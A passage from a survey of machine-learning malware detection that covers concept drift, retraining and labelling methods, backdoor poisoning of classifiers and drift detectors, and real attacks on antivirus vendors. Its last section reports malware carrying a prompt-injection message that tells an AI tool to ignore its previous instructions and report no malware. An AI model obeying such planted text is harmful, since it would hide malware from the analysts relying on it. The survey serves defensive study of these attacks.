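
The share of malware in the test also affects the scores. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, and the decay seemed to disappear. But a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps range from 6% to about 19%.

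Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a realistic test. All training files must be older than all test files, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same periods, and the share of malware in the test must match the real world. They also proposed a single measure of how well a classifier holds up over N periods, the area under time (AUT):

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

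Here f(k) is the classifier's score in period k, usually a month, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7.

The time-ordered test also changed the classifiers' ranking. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original papers, but over the two test years a neural network that used Drebin's features came first with an AUT of 0.64, ahead of Drebin at 0.58 and MaMaDroid at 0.32.

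### How a fixed model decays

BODMAS is a dated collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs, with the malware sorted into families. Saul and colleagues trained boosted trees on the files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested them on each of the next twelve months. They used only files for which they could get sandbox reports. F1 stayed fairly steady for eight months and then fell from about 0.975 to 0.91. The table shows how much malware the trees missed in some of those months:

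| Month | Missed, families in the training data | Missed, new families | Share of malware from new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50% | 3.4% |
| January 2020 | 3.8% | 34% | 3.2% |
| April 2020 | 2.9% | 10% | 5.2% |
| July 2020 | 11% | 7.5% | 23% |
| September 2020 | 15% | 27% | 15% |

At first, the classifier's obvious weakness was new families, but these were rare. By September 2020, about three quarters of the files it missed belonged to families it had trained on. Those families had changed so much that the old examples no longer represented them well.

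Android classifiers can decay faster. Chen and colleagues trained one on a year of apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A classifier that was never updated missed an average of 38% of malware over seven years.

A newer collection, *EMBER2024* (2025), contains more than 3.2 million files in six formats. It includes a separate set of evasive malware for testing whether a classifier that does well on ordinary files also catches difficult ones. According to Alharbi and Syed, its developers suggest that its revised features resist small changes over time. Some of its files still have unreliable dates. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, which studied drift on EMBER2024, excluded about 10% of the samples because the date in the file didn't fit the date when VirusTotal first received it.

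### How many labels retraining needs

The simplest remedy is to label every new file and retrain each month. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with active learning, in which the classifier selects the files to label. They used uncertainty sampling, which selects files near the boundary, as Sculley and Wachman's spam filter did. The last column assumes 80 files a day, an estimate they cite for what an average company can label by hand:

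| Files labelled each month | Labels over two years | AUT of Drebin's F1 | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 45 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 90 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 900 |

The first 709 labels produced more than half of the possible improvement. But labels could not make up for poor features. MaMaDroid reached only 0.68 with every app labelled, less than Drebin reached with 1% labelled.

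Letting Drebin withhold uncertain verdicts raised its AUT to 0.72 without new labels, but it also quarantined 10,283 apps that someone would have to examine.

Waiting for reliable labels leaves a gap in protection. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts become stable after about a year, and by then much of the malware is outdated.

### Training on the classifier's own guesses

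DroidEvolver, an Android system, avoids the wait by labelling new apps itself and updating on those labels as if they were correct. According to Chen and colleagues, later research found that errors in these labels quickly poison the classifier.

For example, suppose a linear classifier gives a new trojan a score of −0.2, made up of four features with a weight of −0.05 each. Scores below zero mean harmless, so the classifier labels the trojan harmless. If it then applies the passive-aggressive rule using that label, it lowers each weight by 0.2 so that the score reaches −1. Suppose a variant shares three of these features and has another with a weight of +0.5. It would have scored +0.35 and raised an alarm before the update, but now it scores −0.25 and gets through. The first mistake caused the second without anyone attacking the training data.

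A common precaution is to train the classifier only on verdicts it is very confident about. This excludes many borderline errors but not confident ones, which an attacker can try to cause. *ADAPT*, which uses self-labelling to follow changes in malware, acknowledges that someone could plant samples in the unlabelled data to make false negatives or false positives persist. It says self-labelling methods may withstand random label errors to some extent, but calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge.

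### Choosing files for analysts to label

Chen and colleagues wanted to make better use of a small number of human labels. Uncertainty sampling is hard to outperform, but a classifier can misclassify a new malware family with high confidence. Their method instead checks whether a new app resembles the labelled apps that share its predicted class.

It first trains a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each app into a point. The training favours certain distances between pairs of points:

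- Two malicious apps from the same family should be as close together as possible.
- Two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be at most a distance m apart.
- A harmless app and a malicious one should be at least 2m apart.

An earlier system, CADE, separated malware families from each other as strongly as it separated malware from harmless apps. When most apps were harmless, it often placed new families among them. The new rules keep all malware in the same region, so an unknown family is more likely to end up near other malware.

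To decide which apps need a label, the program predicts whether each new one is malicious. It then pairs the app with labelled apps and measures how badly the distances between them violate the rules, assuming the prediction is right. A large average violation means the app doesn't fit its predicted class, so the program sends it to an analyst, who supplies a verdict and a family name. The program adds these apps to the training set and continues training from its current weights. Chen and colleagues found that this could work much better than retraining from scratch, probably because continuing gives more weight to the few new samples.

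They tested the method on Android apps from 2012 to 2018. The first classifier trained on a year of apps. After that, analysts labelled 200 apps a month, and the test was always on the following month:

| Method | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier active-learning method | 14% | 0.86% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 9% | 0.48% |

In one setting, the new method needed an eighth as many labels to reach the same performance. It did better partly because, unlike the older method, it selected samples from the malware family causing the most misses.

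Human labels keep the classifier from reinforcing its own guesses, but an attacker may be able to influence which files the analysts see. If analysts can label only 200 apps a month, an attacker who submits several hundred odd but harmless apps might use up most of those labels. Malware that looks like an ordinary harmless app might never reach an analyst. Even without interference, a malware family that appears just after a monthly update can spread for weeks before the classifier is trained to detect it.

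### Replaying old samples

Training a neural network further from its current weights can make it forget older malware, just as network intrusion detectors forgot old attacks in the tests. Continual learning is meant to prevent this, often by storing some old samples and mixing them into each new round of training. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of replay with active learning, for cases where only a fifth of the early data has labels.

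SEED does not guess a label for each unlabelled file. It looks for the most similar labelled file in its stored collection and trains the network to give both the same verdict. If p and q are the network's outputs for the two files, each a pair of probabilities for harmless and malicious, the penalty is

−log(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)

Suppose the labelled file gets (0.9, 0.1). If the unlabelled file gets the same output, the penalty is 0.20. If it gets (0.2, 0.8), the penalty is 1.35, and training pulls the two outputs together. SEED skips an unlabelled file if nothing in the collection is similar enough. It also restricts each update to directions that should interfere little with what the network has learned about malware.

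In later months, analysts label a small number of files. Amalapuram and colleagues first selected the files least like anything in the stored collection, but most of these were harmless and the classifier got worse. Selecting the files closest to the stored samples, half near harmless software and half near malware, worked better. With this method, however, analysts might never see a completely new kind of malware if it resembles neither group.

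The table shows how well the methods recognised malware in the later months. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over time as in the AUT:

| Method | Early files with labels | BODMAS | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | All | 0.795 | 0.879 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 20% | 0.613 | 0.780 |
| SEED | 20% | 0.810 | 0.855 |

SEED therefore lost little or nothing from the missing labels. But when every early file had a label, A-GEM, an older continual-learning method, did better than SEED on Android apps, scoring 0.938 on AndroZoo.

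A wrong label does more damage in a stored collection, because the classifier trains on it again in every later round. Amalapuram and colleagues therefore tested delays of one, three and eleven months before adding new samples, to let antivirus verdicts settle. The delay also gives a defender more time to find planted samples, although the researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know the training data or the algorithm.

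### Retraining only when the data change

A drift detector can save work by signalling when retraining is necessary. In the tests by Berruz Chungata and colleagues, the preferred detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of a batch of files. For each new batch, it calculates

r = files outside the boundary / files inside it

If r changes by more than a set threshold, the program retrains both the classifier and the detector. The researchers also tried a detector that groups files into clusters and checks whether the clusters have become more or less distinct, and a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. For a neural network, the results were:

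| When the neural network retrains | Accuracy | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| When the statistical test signals drift | 93.8% | 69% |
| When the clusters change | 94.8% | 58% |
| When the one-class machine signals drift | 94.9% | 65% |
| After every batch | 96.7% | None |

The ranking of the detectors is tentative because it comes from the same favourable tests on telling malware families apart that the opening section described. The rule-based study on EMBER2024 also found that no drift detector was best for every pair of families. It trained decision trees on successive periods and checked whether changes in their rules correlated with a later loss of accuracy. Only one combination of measure and period length gave a positive correlation for all the family pairs, and it used two-month periods.

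The three detectors in the table signal drift without labels, but retraining the classifier still requires them. The statistical test and the clustering method compare only neighbouring batches, so an attacker who changes the data slightly in each batch might stay below the threshold every time, much as in the slow poisoning of the backbone detector.

### Rules about behaviour instead of retraining

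Trident is an attempt to avoid retraining altogether. Saul and colleagues gave sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious files from the first month of BODMAS to Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. For each report, the model wrote rules describing suspicious behaviour, such as hiding a copy of the program in a system folder. The researchers tested the resulting 13,998 rules on 7,006 harmless files and discarded any that matched a harmless file or didn't work properly. They then grouped the remaining 8,648 rules by behaviour.

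The rules classify a file as harmless if none of them match, as malicious if more than six groups match, and as uncertain otherwise. Trident then takes a majority vote among the rules, boosted trees trained on static features, and the language model's classification based on the report. To save money, it runs the language model only when the rules and the trees give different results.

The results are averages over all the test months:

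| Detector | Malware detected | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Boosted trees, updated monthly with 1% new labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Unlike the fixed trees, Trident did not get worse over the year. The behavioural rules, with the language model classifying uncertain cases, missed between 3% and 7% of malware from known families in every month. In October 2019, they missed 24% of the files from new families, while the trees missed 50%.

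The language model was not accurate enough by itself. In a trial on 1,000 reports, it recognised 96% of malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless files. Trident's false-alarm rate is much lower, but most of its alarms can still be false where malware is rare. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, about 24% of Trident's alarms would be real, compared with 9% for the fixed trees.

BODMAS is also several years older than the language model, which may have learned about some of the test files during its own training. To check this, Saul and colleagues generated new rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 other files from that year. The rules detected 93.9%, compared with 94.2% on BODMAS. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the detection rate, but the check included no new harmless software and covered too short a period to measure decay.

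An attacker can't poison a system like Trident through the files it scans, because it doesn't learn from them. The collection of harmless files used to test the rules may be more vulnerable. One harmless program that shows a certain behaviour is enough to remove every rule that matches it, so an attacker who got the right program into the collection could create a blind spot. A malware author could also put instructions for the language model in file names or other text that the sandbox records.

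### Poisoning through the drift detector

Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use a drift detector to get poisoned files into the training data. Each month, analysts examine the 500 files that the drift detector ranks as most unusual. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file as benign and the file is not among those 500.

The two drift detectors tested were CADE and Transcendent. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class, compared with the usual distance for that class. Transcendent calculates what share of a class's training files fit the class no better than the new file does. A file looks normal if this share is high for its predicted class and low for the other. Transcendent's score is the first share multiplied by one minus the second. If the shares are 0.03 and 0.01, for example, the score is 0.03 × (1 − 0.01), or about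 0.03, which is low enough to suggest drift.

The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and uses it to find one set of changes that makes malware look harmless. To poison the classifier, the attacker makes the same changes to harmless programs and submits them. The drift detector selects these programs because they look unusual, and analysts correctly label them harmless. After retraining, the classifier associates the changes with harmless software, so malware with the same changes is more likely to pass. This attack, a targeted form of poisoning called a backdoor, needs no false labels.

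The table compares the attack with evasion alone, in which the attacker changes the malware but doesn't touch the training data. The figures are the share of malware that fooled the classifier, without counting the drift detector:

| Collection and permitted changes | Evasion alone | With poisoned training files |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, small changes | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| BODMAS, largest changes | 100% | 100% |
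| AndroZoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| AndroZoo, 500 features | 98.9% | Almost 100% |

Poisoning made a clear difference only when the attacker could make few or small changes. With larger changes, evasion already worked nearly every time.

However, larger changes could make the drift detector CADE more likely to send a file to an analyst, because they produced feature values unlike anything in the training data. Adding more poisoned files could also make the attack less successful. CADE's neural network has to reconstruct each file from its position among the others, so it has to keep the poisoned files apart from one another. When too many were close to the centre of the harmless class, a small network moved them outwards, and malware with the same changes began to look unusual. In one series of tests, the malware's average distance from the centre doubled as the number of poisoned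 files rose from 100 to 1,000.

There is still little evidence on poisoning continually retrained malware classifiers. Yang and colleagues know of no earlier attack on a malware drift detector, and their experiment covers only one round of retraining. Every file added in that round came from the attacker, which gave the poison more influence than it would likely have in practice. The experiment therefore can't show whether a backdoor would survive months of retraining on mostly genuine files, or whether an attacker could build one gradually.

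Researchers have also only recently tested whether malware can evade these detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines AdvDA, a Windows detector that adapts to new malware each month using few labels. Its developers had tested its accuracy only on files that nobody had altered to evade it. The paper says the same is true of other drift-adaptation methods.

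## Attacks on commercial virus detectors and on the labels they share

Most attacks on malware classifiers have taken place in laboratories. Antivirus companies keep their models and training data secret, which makes their products harder to study, but several attacks on these products have been documented. Some got malware past an already trained classifier, and others corrupted the files and verdicts that antivirus companies share and learn from.

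### The Cylance bypass

BlackBerry's antivirus subsidiary Cylance used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that they could get most malware past it, without changing the malicious code, by adding content from a popular game that the product trusted.

The Cylance bypass worked on all ten programs in a list of the top malware for May 2019, and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker would need little effort to get a malicious file through.

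Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal", as SC Media reported, but it admitted the weakness and sent customers an automatic update within three days. The update checked for tampering, limited how much certain features could affect the score and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticised Skylight for publishing without first warning Cylance. Skylight did withhold the name of the game.

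The bypass resembles the good-word attack on spam filters, in which added harmless content outweighs the signs of harm. A classifier that ignored all signs of harmlessness would resist such attacks but block more legitimate programs, such as an installer with compressed code that looks suspicious but other content that is familiar.

According to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, Cylance's product also had a second model that could override the main one by classifying a file as trustworthy. Malware therefore only had to resemble such a file to get through. Cylance could have used a list of exact digital fingerprints to let the game through without helping malware that resembled it, but it would have had to add a new fingerprint after every update.

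The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could use similar tricks on the remaining features. It advised security companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Cylance said that its models needed periodic retraining, so they learned online only in the broad sense.

### How one company's verdict becomes another's label

Antivirus companies can't examine every new file by hand, so they exchange samples and look at one another's verdicts, often through VirusTotal. If ten products label a file a trojan, an analyst at an eleventh company has a good idea of where to start. But a company can also copy the verdict without examining the file.

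Product tests encouraged antivirus vendors to copy each other's verdicts. Magazines liked tests with huge numbers of files, but the testers could check only some of the files and relied partly on other products' verdicts for the rest. A product could therefore lose points for correctly passing a harmless file that its competitors had wrongly flagged.

*On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky Lab's research site Securelist, describes two demonstrations of the problem. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious. Some months after the magazine uploaded the file to VirusTotal, more than 20 products were flagging it.

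Kaspersky repeated the experiment before a press event in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, falsely flagged ten of them as malicious and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the same ten files. Kaspersky acknowledged that some of these companies might have made the mistake independently because their rules were too aggressive. The article does not give the results for the other ten files, which would have helped to distinguish copying from independent mistakes.

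Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test without giving a false verdict of its own. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and described them as harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and within a week half of all the products did.

Copied verdicts are misleading because they look like independent evidence. Suppose a company labels a file malicious once five other products flag it. If one product mistakenly flags a harmless file and four others copy its verdict, the company counts five votes, although only one product has analysed the file. The company then adds a sixth vote, which makes the verdict more convincing to everyone else.

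Kaspersky blamed the tests and wanted magazines to pay for more realistic ones, in which products face malware that is running. The rival company ESET replied in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that the problem was a lack of validation, which a different type of test would not fix. ESET's point also applies to training data, since running a file doesn't help if nobody checks its label.

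### The attack on Microsoft in 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took eight hours to correct it. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) explains that someone had caused it deliberately. A day earlier, Microsoft's automated systems had received hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware.

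According to Batchelder and Jia's *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), the fragments made the files look malicious, so Microsoft's system automatically wrote signatures for them. It based some of these signatures on the harmless code in the files, so they also matched the genuine programs. This was a real case of the allergy attack that Chung and Mok had described in 2006, in which an attacker uses malicious-looking content to make a detector write a signature for harmless content.

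The first wave contained only about 300 files, none of which Microsoft had ever seen on a customer's computer. Many companies added detections for them and passed the files on. From late April, someone submitted about 2,000 more meaningless files and almost caused another false alarm. Two of the planted files reached the August test collection of AV-Test, a German testing laboratory. Its tests could then have rewarded products for detecting files made only to mislead them.

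Microsoft taught its system to recognise such files and made its signatures stricter. It also began to monitor reports from users' computers for anomalies, and wanted companies that share a sample to state where it came from. Stating the source addresses the main weakness, because a file that has only appeared on VirusTotal is probably not a threat, even if many products flag it.

### The allegations against Kaspersky Lab

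Whoever attacked Microsoft has still not been publicly identified. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of spending more than ten years secretly tricking competitors into flagging harmless files, mostly between 2009 and 2013. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carries the Reuters story, names Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the alleged targets. The former employees said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly because he felt smaller rivals were copying his software.

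Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called such actions "unethical, dishonest and illegal". It said its 2010 experiment was a single test with harmless files, which it had made public. The company said it had been a victim itself in 2012, when someone tricked its software into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming service Steam. Eugene Kaspersky also called the allegations false in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015).

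The published evidence doesn't settle whether Kaspersky carried out such attacks. The former employees gave no detailed account of any specific attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Sharov, whose company was a competitor, doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

There is better evidence that the attacks happened than of who was behind them. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found altered versions of many network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted to have some fun. By 2015, security executives considered false positives much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to trust one another's verdicts.

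### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

A later case in ATLAS involves files derived from real malware. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that the uploader had turned one original file into many variants with a program that rewrites code.

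Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as the same ransomware. A classifier trained on these files may learn to recognise traces of the rewriting program instead of the ransomware, and may also overestimate how common the family is.

MITRE lists the case as a real incident from 2020 with an unknown attacker, and says that the variants poisoned the training data. The record doesn't cite a published report, measure the effect on any classifier or give a motive. The uploader may have wanted to find out which variants the products would miss, rather than to corrupt their training data.

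### Hidden triggers in contributed files

In the Microsoft attack, the planted files received wrong labels, which someone could notice and correct. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies a kind of backdoor that needs no false labels, which Yang and colleagues later used against drift detectors. The attacker adds a combination of feature values, called a trigger, to harmless programs and uploads them to a sharing platform. If a company trains its classifier on these programs, the classifier can mistake malware with the same trigger for harmless software.

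Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER, which has 600,000 labelled Windows files for training. They chose the trigger with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's score. In the case most favourable to the attacker, the trigger could use any eight of the 2,351 features. With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, boosted trees recognised less than 3% of the trigger-carrying malware they would otherwise have caught. With 1,500 poisoned files, they still missed more than half of it. Results on ordinary files hardly changed, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

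Severi and colleagues repeated the test with only the 17 features they could change in actual files, and compared two kinds of trigger. One set influential features to rare values, which are easy for a classifier to learn but also conspicuous. The other used a combination of values that already occurred in many harmless programs.

They then tried to remove the poisoned files with an isolation forest, a program that looks for unusual items by measuring how easily it can separate each one from the rest. The attack used 6,000 poisoned files in each case:

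| Classifier and trigger | Marked malware missed, no defence | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, rare values | 41% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Boosted trees, common combination | 17% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, rare values | 59% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, common combination | 15% | 175 | 13,289 |

The defence caught every poisoned file with the conspicuous trigger and almost none with the common one. The attacker therefore has to choose between a strong backdoor and one that is hard to find. The defence worked only when it used the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Two other defences each removed at least 45,000 harmless files and still left more than a third of the poisoned ones.

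The attack also worked on other file types. A linear Android classifier recognised only 43% of the marked malware after 2% of its training data was poisoned, and a PDF classifier recognised 21% after 1.5% was poisoned. The attack was less effective when the attacker knew less. An attacker who had a fifth of the Windows training data, practised on a different type of classifier and used the less conspicuous trigger made the boosted trees miss about 11% of marked malware at 1% poisoning, and up to 40% at 4%.

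Adding the trigger could also break the malware. When the researchers ran altered files in a sandbox, all the harmless programs kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the malicious ones still behaved maliciously.

An attacker's biggest obstacle may be the number of files needed. According to Severi and colleagues, antivirus companies need tens to hundreds of millions of files for training. One per cent of a training set of 50 million would be 500,000 files, compared with the roughly 300 that caused Microsoft's false alarms. But a company that retrains mainly on recent files gives each one more weight, so an attacker might need far fewer.

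EMBER's labeling rule offers some protection against copied verdicts, though not against this attack. The rule counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, and none of the files in Kaspersky's demonstration would have reached that number. The drawback is that new malware wouldn't reach it at first either.

### What real attackers do

Malware authors routinely test their programs against the products they want to evade. Bursztein describes underground services that check a file against all the main antivirus products, and others that disguise malicious files automatically and guarantee that no product will detect them. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until nothing flags them. These submissions give defenders copies of unfinished malware, which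 may be one reason criminals pay for private tests.

This trial and error requires no knowledge of how a classifier works. It also avoids the problem of keeping the altered program working, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider perhaps the greatest difficulty in attacking malware classifiers. Changing one arbitrary byte may crash the program, and replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads it changes what it does.

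Bursztein advises companies to reveal as little as possible about each verdict, delay it where they can and limit how many files one person can test. These measures are difficult to apply when, as with SnortML, the classifier runs on the customer's equipment, where an attacker can test files in private. Parikh (2018), in *Protecting the Protector*, gives this as a reason for Microsoft to run some of its models on its own servers. Running a model there makes an attacker's tests more visible but doesn't prevent evasion. In 2021, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's server-based models by studying the part of the product that extracts features on the customer's computer. They trained a substitute model, and most of the malware they altered to evade it also got past the real model.

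Attacks on the learning process appear to be less common. Examples include the attacks on Microsoft and its competitors and the mass false reports to Gmail. Parikh also mentions artificial traffic meant to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher.

ATLAS is a poor guide to how common each kind of attack is, because malware gets past scanners so often that nobody adds an entry each time. Of its first fifteen cases, six concern detectors of malware, malicious traffic or spam. Five are evasion exercises by researchers, and the only real incident is the poisoning on VirusTotal.

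Evasion probably dominates because it takes less effort and time. Someone who writes a new trojan can find out within minutes whether a product detects it, while a poisoner has to wait for the next retraining and hope that the company uses the planted files. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers generally use simple tactics against machine learning systems, rather than the mathematical optimisation that much research assumes.

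The known poisoning attacks fit that description. They relied on large numbers of uploads or reports, and the best-documented ones against antivirus products caused false alarms rather than letting malware through. None is known to have planted a hidden trigger, but one could have gone unnoticed. A working backdoor might look like ordinary missed malware, whereas a false alarm on a popular printer brings thousands of complaints.

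### Instructions to AI tools hidden in malware

Some malware now contains text meant for the language models that help analysts examine files. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a sample, uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, that contained a message telling an AI model to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message did not work on the models Check Point tested, and the program looked more like an unfinished experiment than a working threat.

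One failed attempt is weak evidence about how well a more carefully written message would work. The risk depends on how much influence the language model has over the final verdict. In Trident, hidden instructions couldn't change the verdict when the behavioural rules and the boosted trees agree, but when they disagree, the language model's vote decides it.
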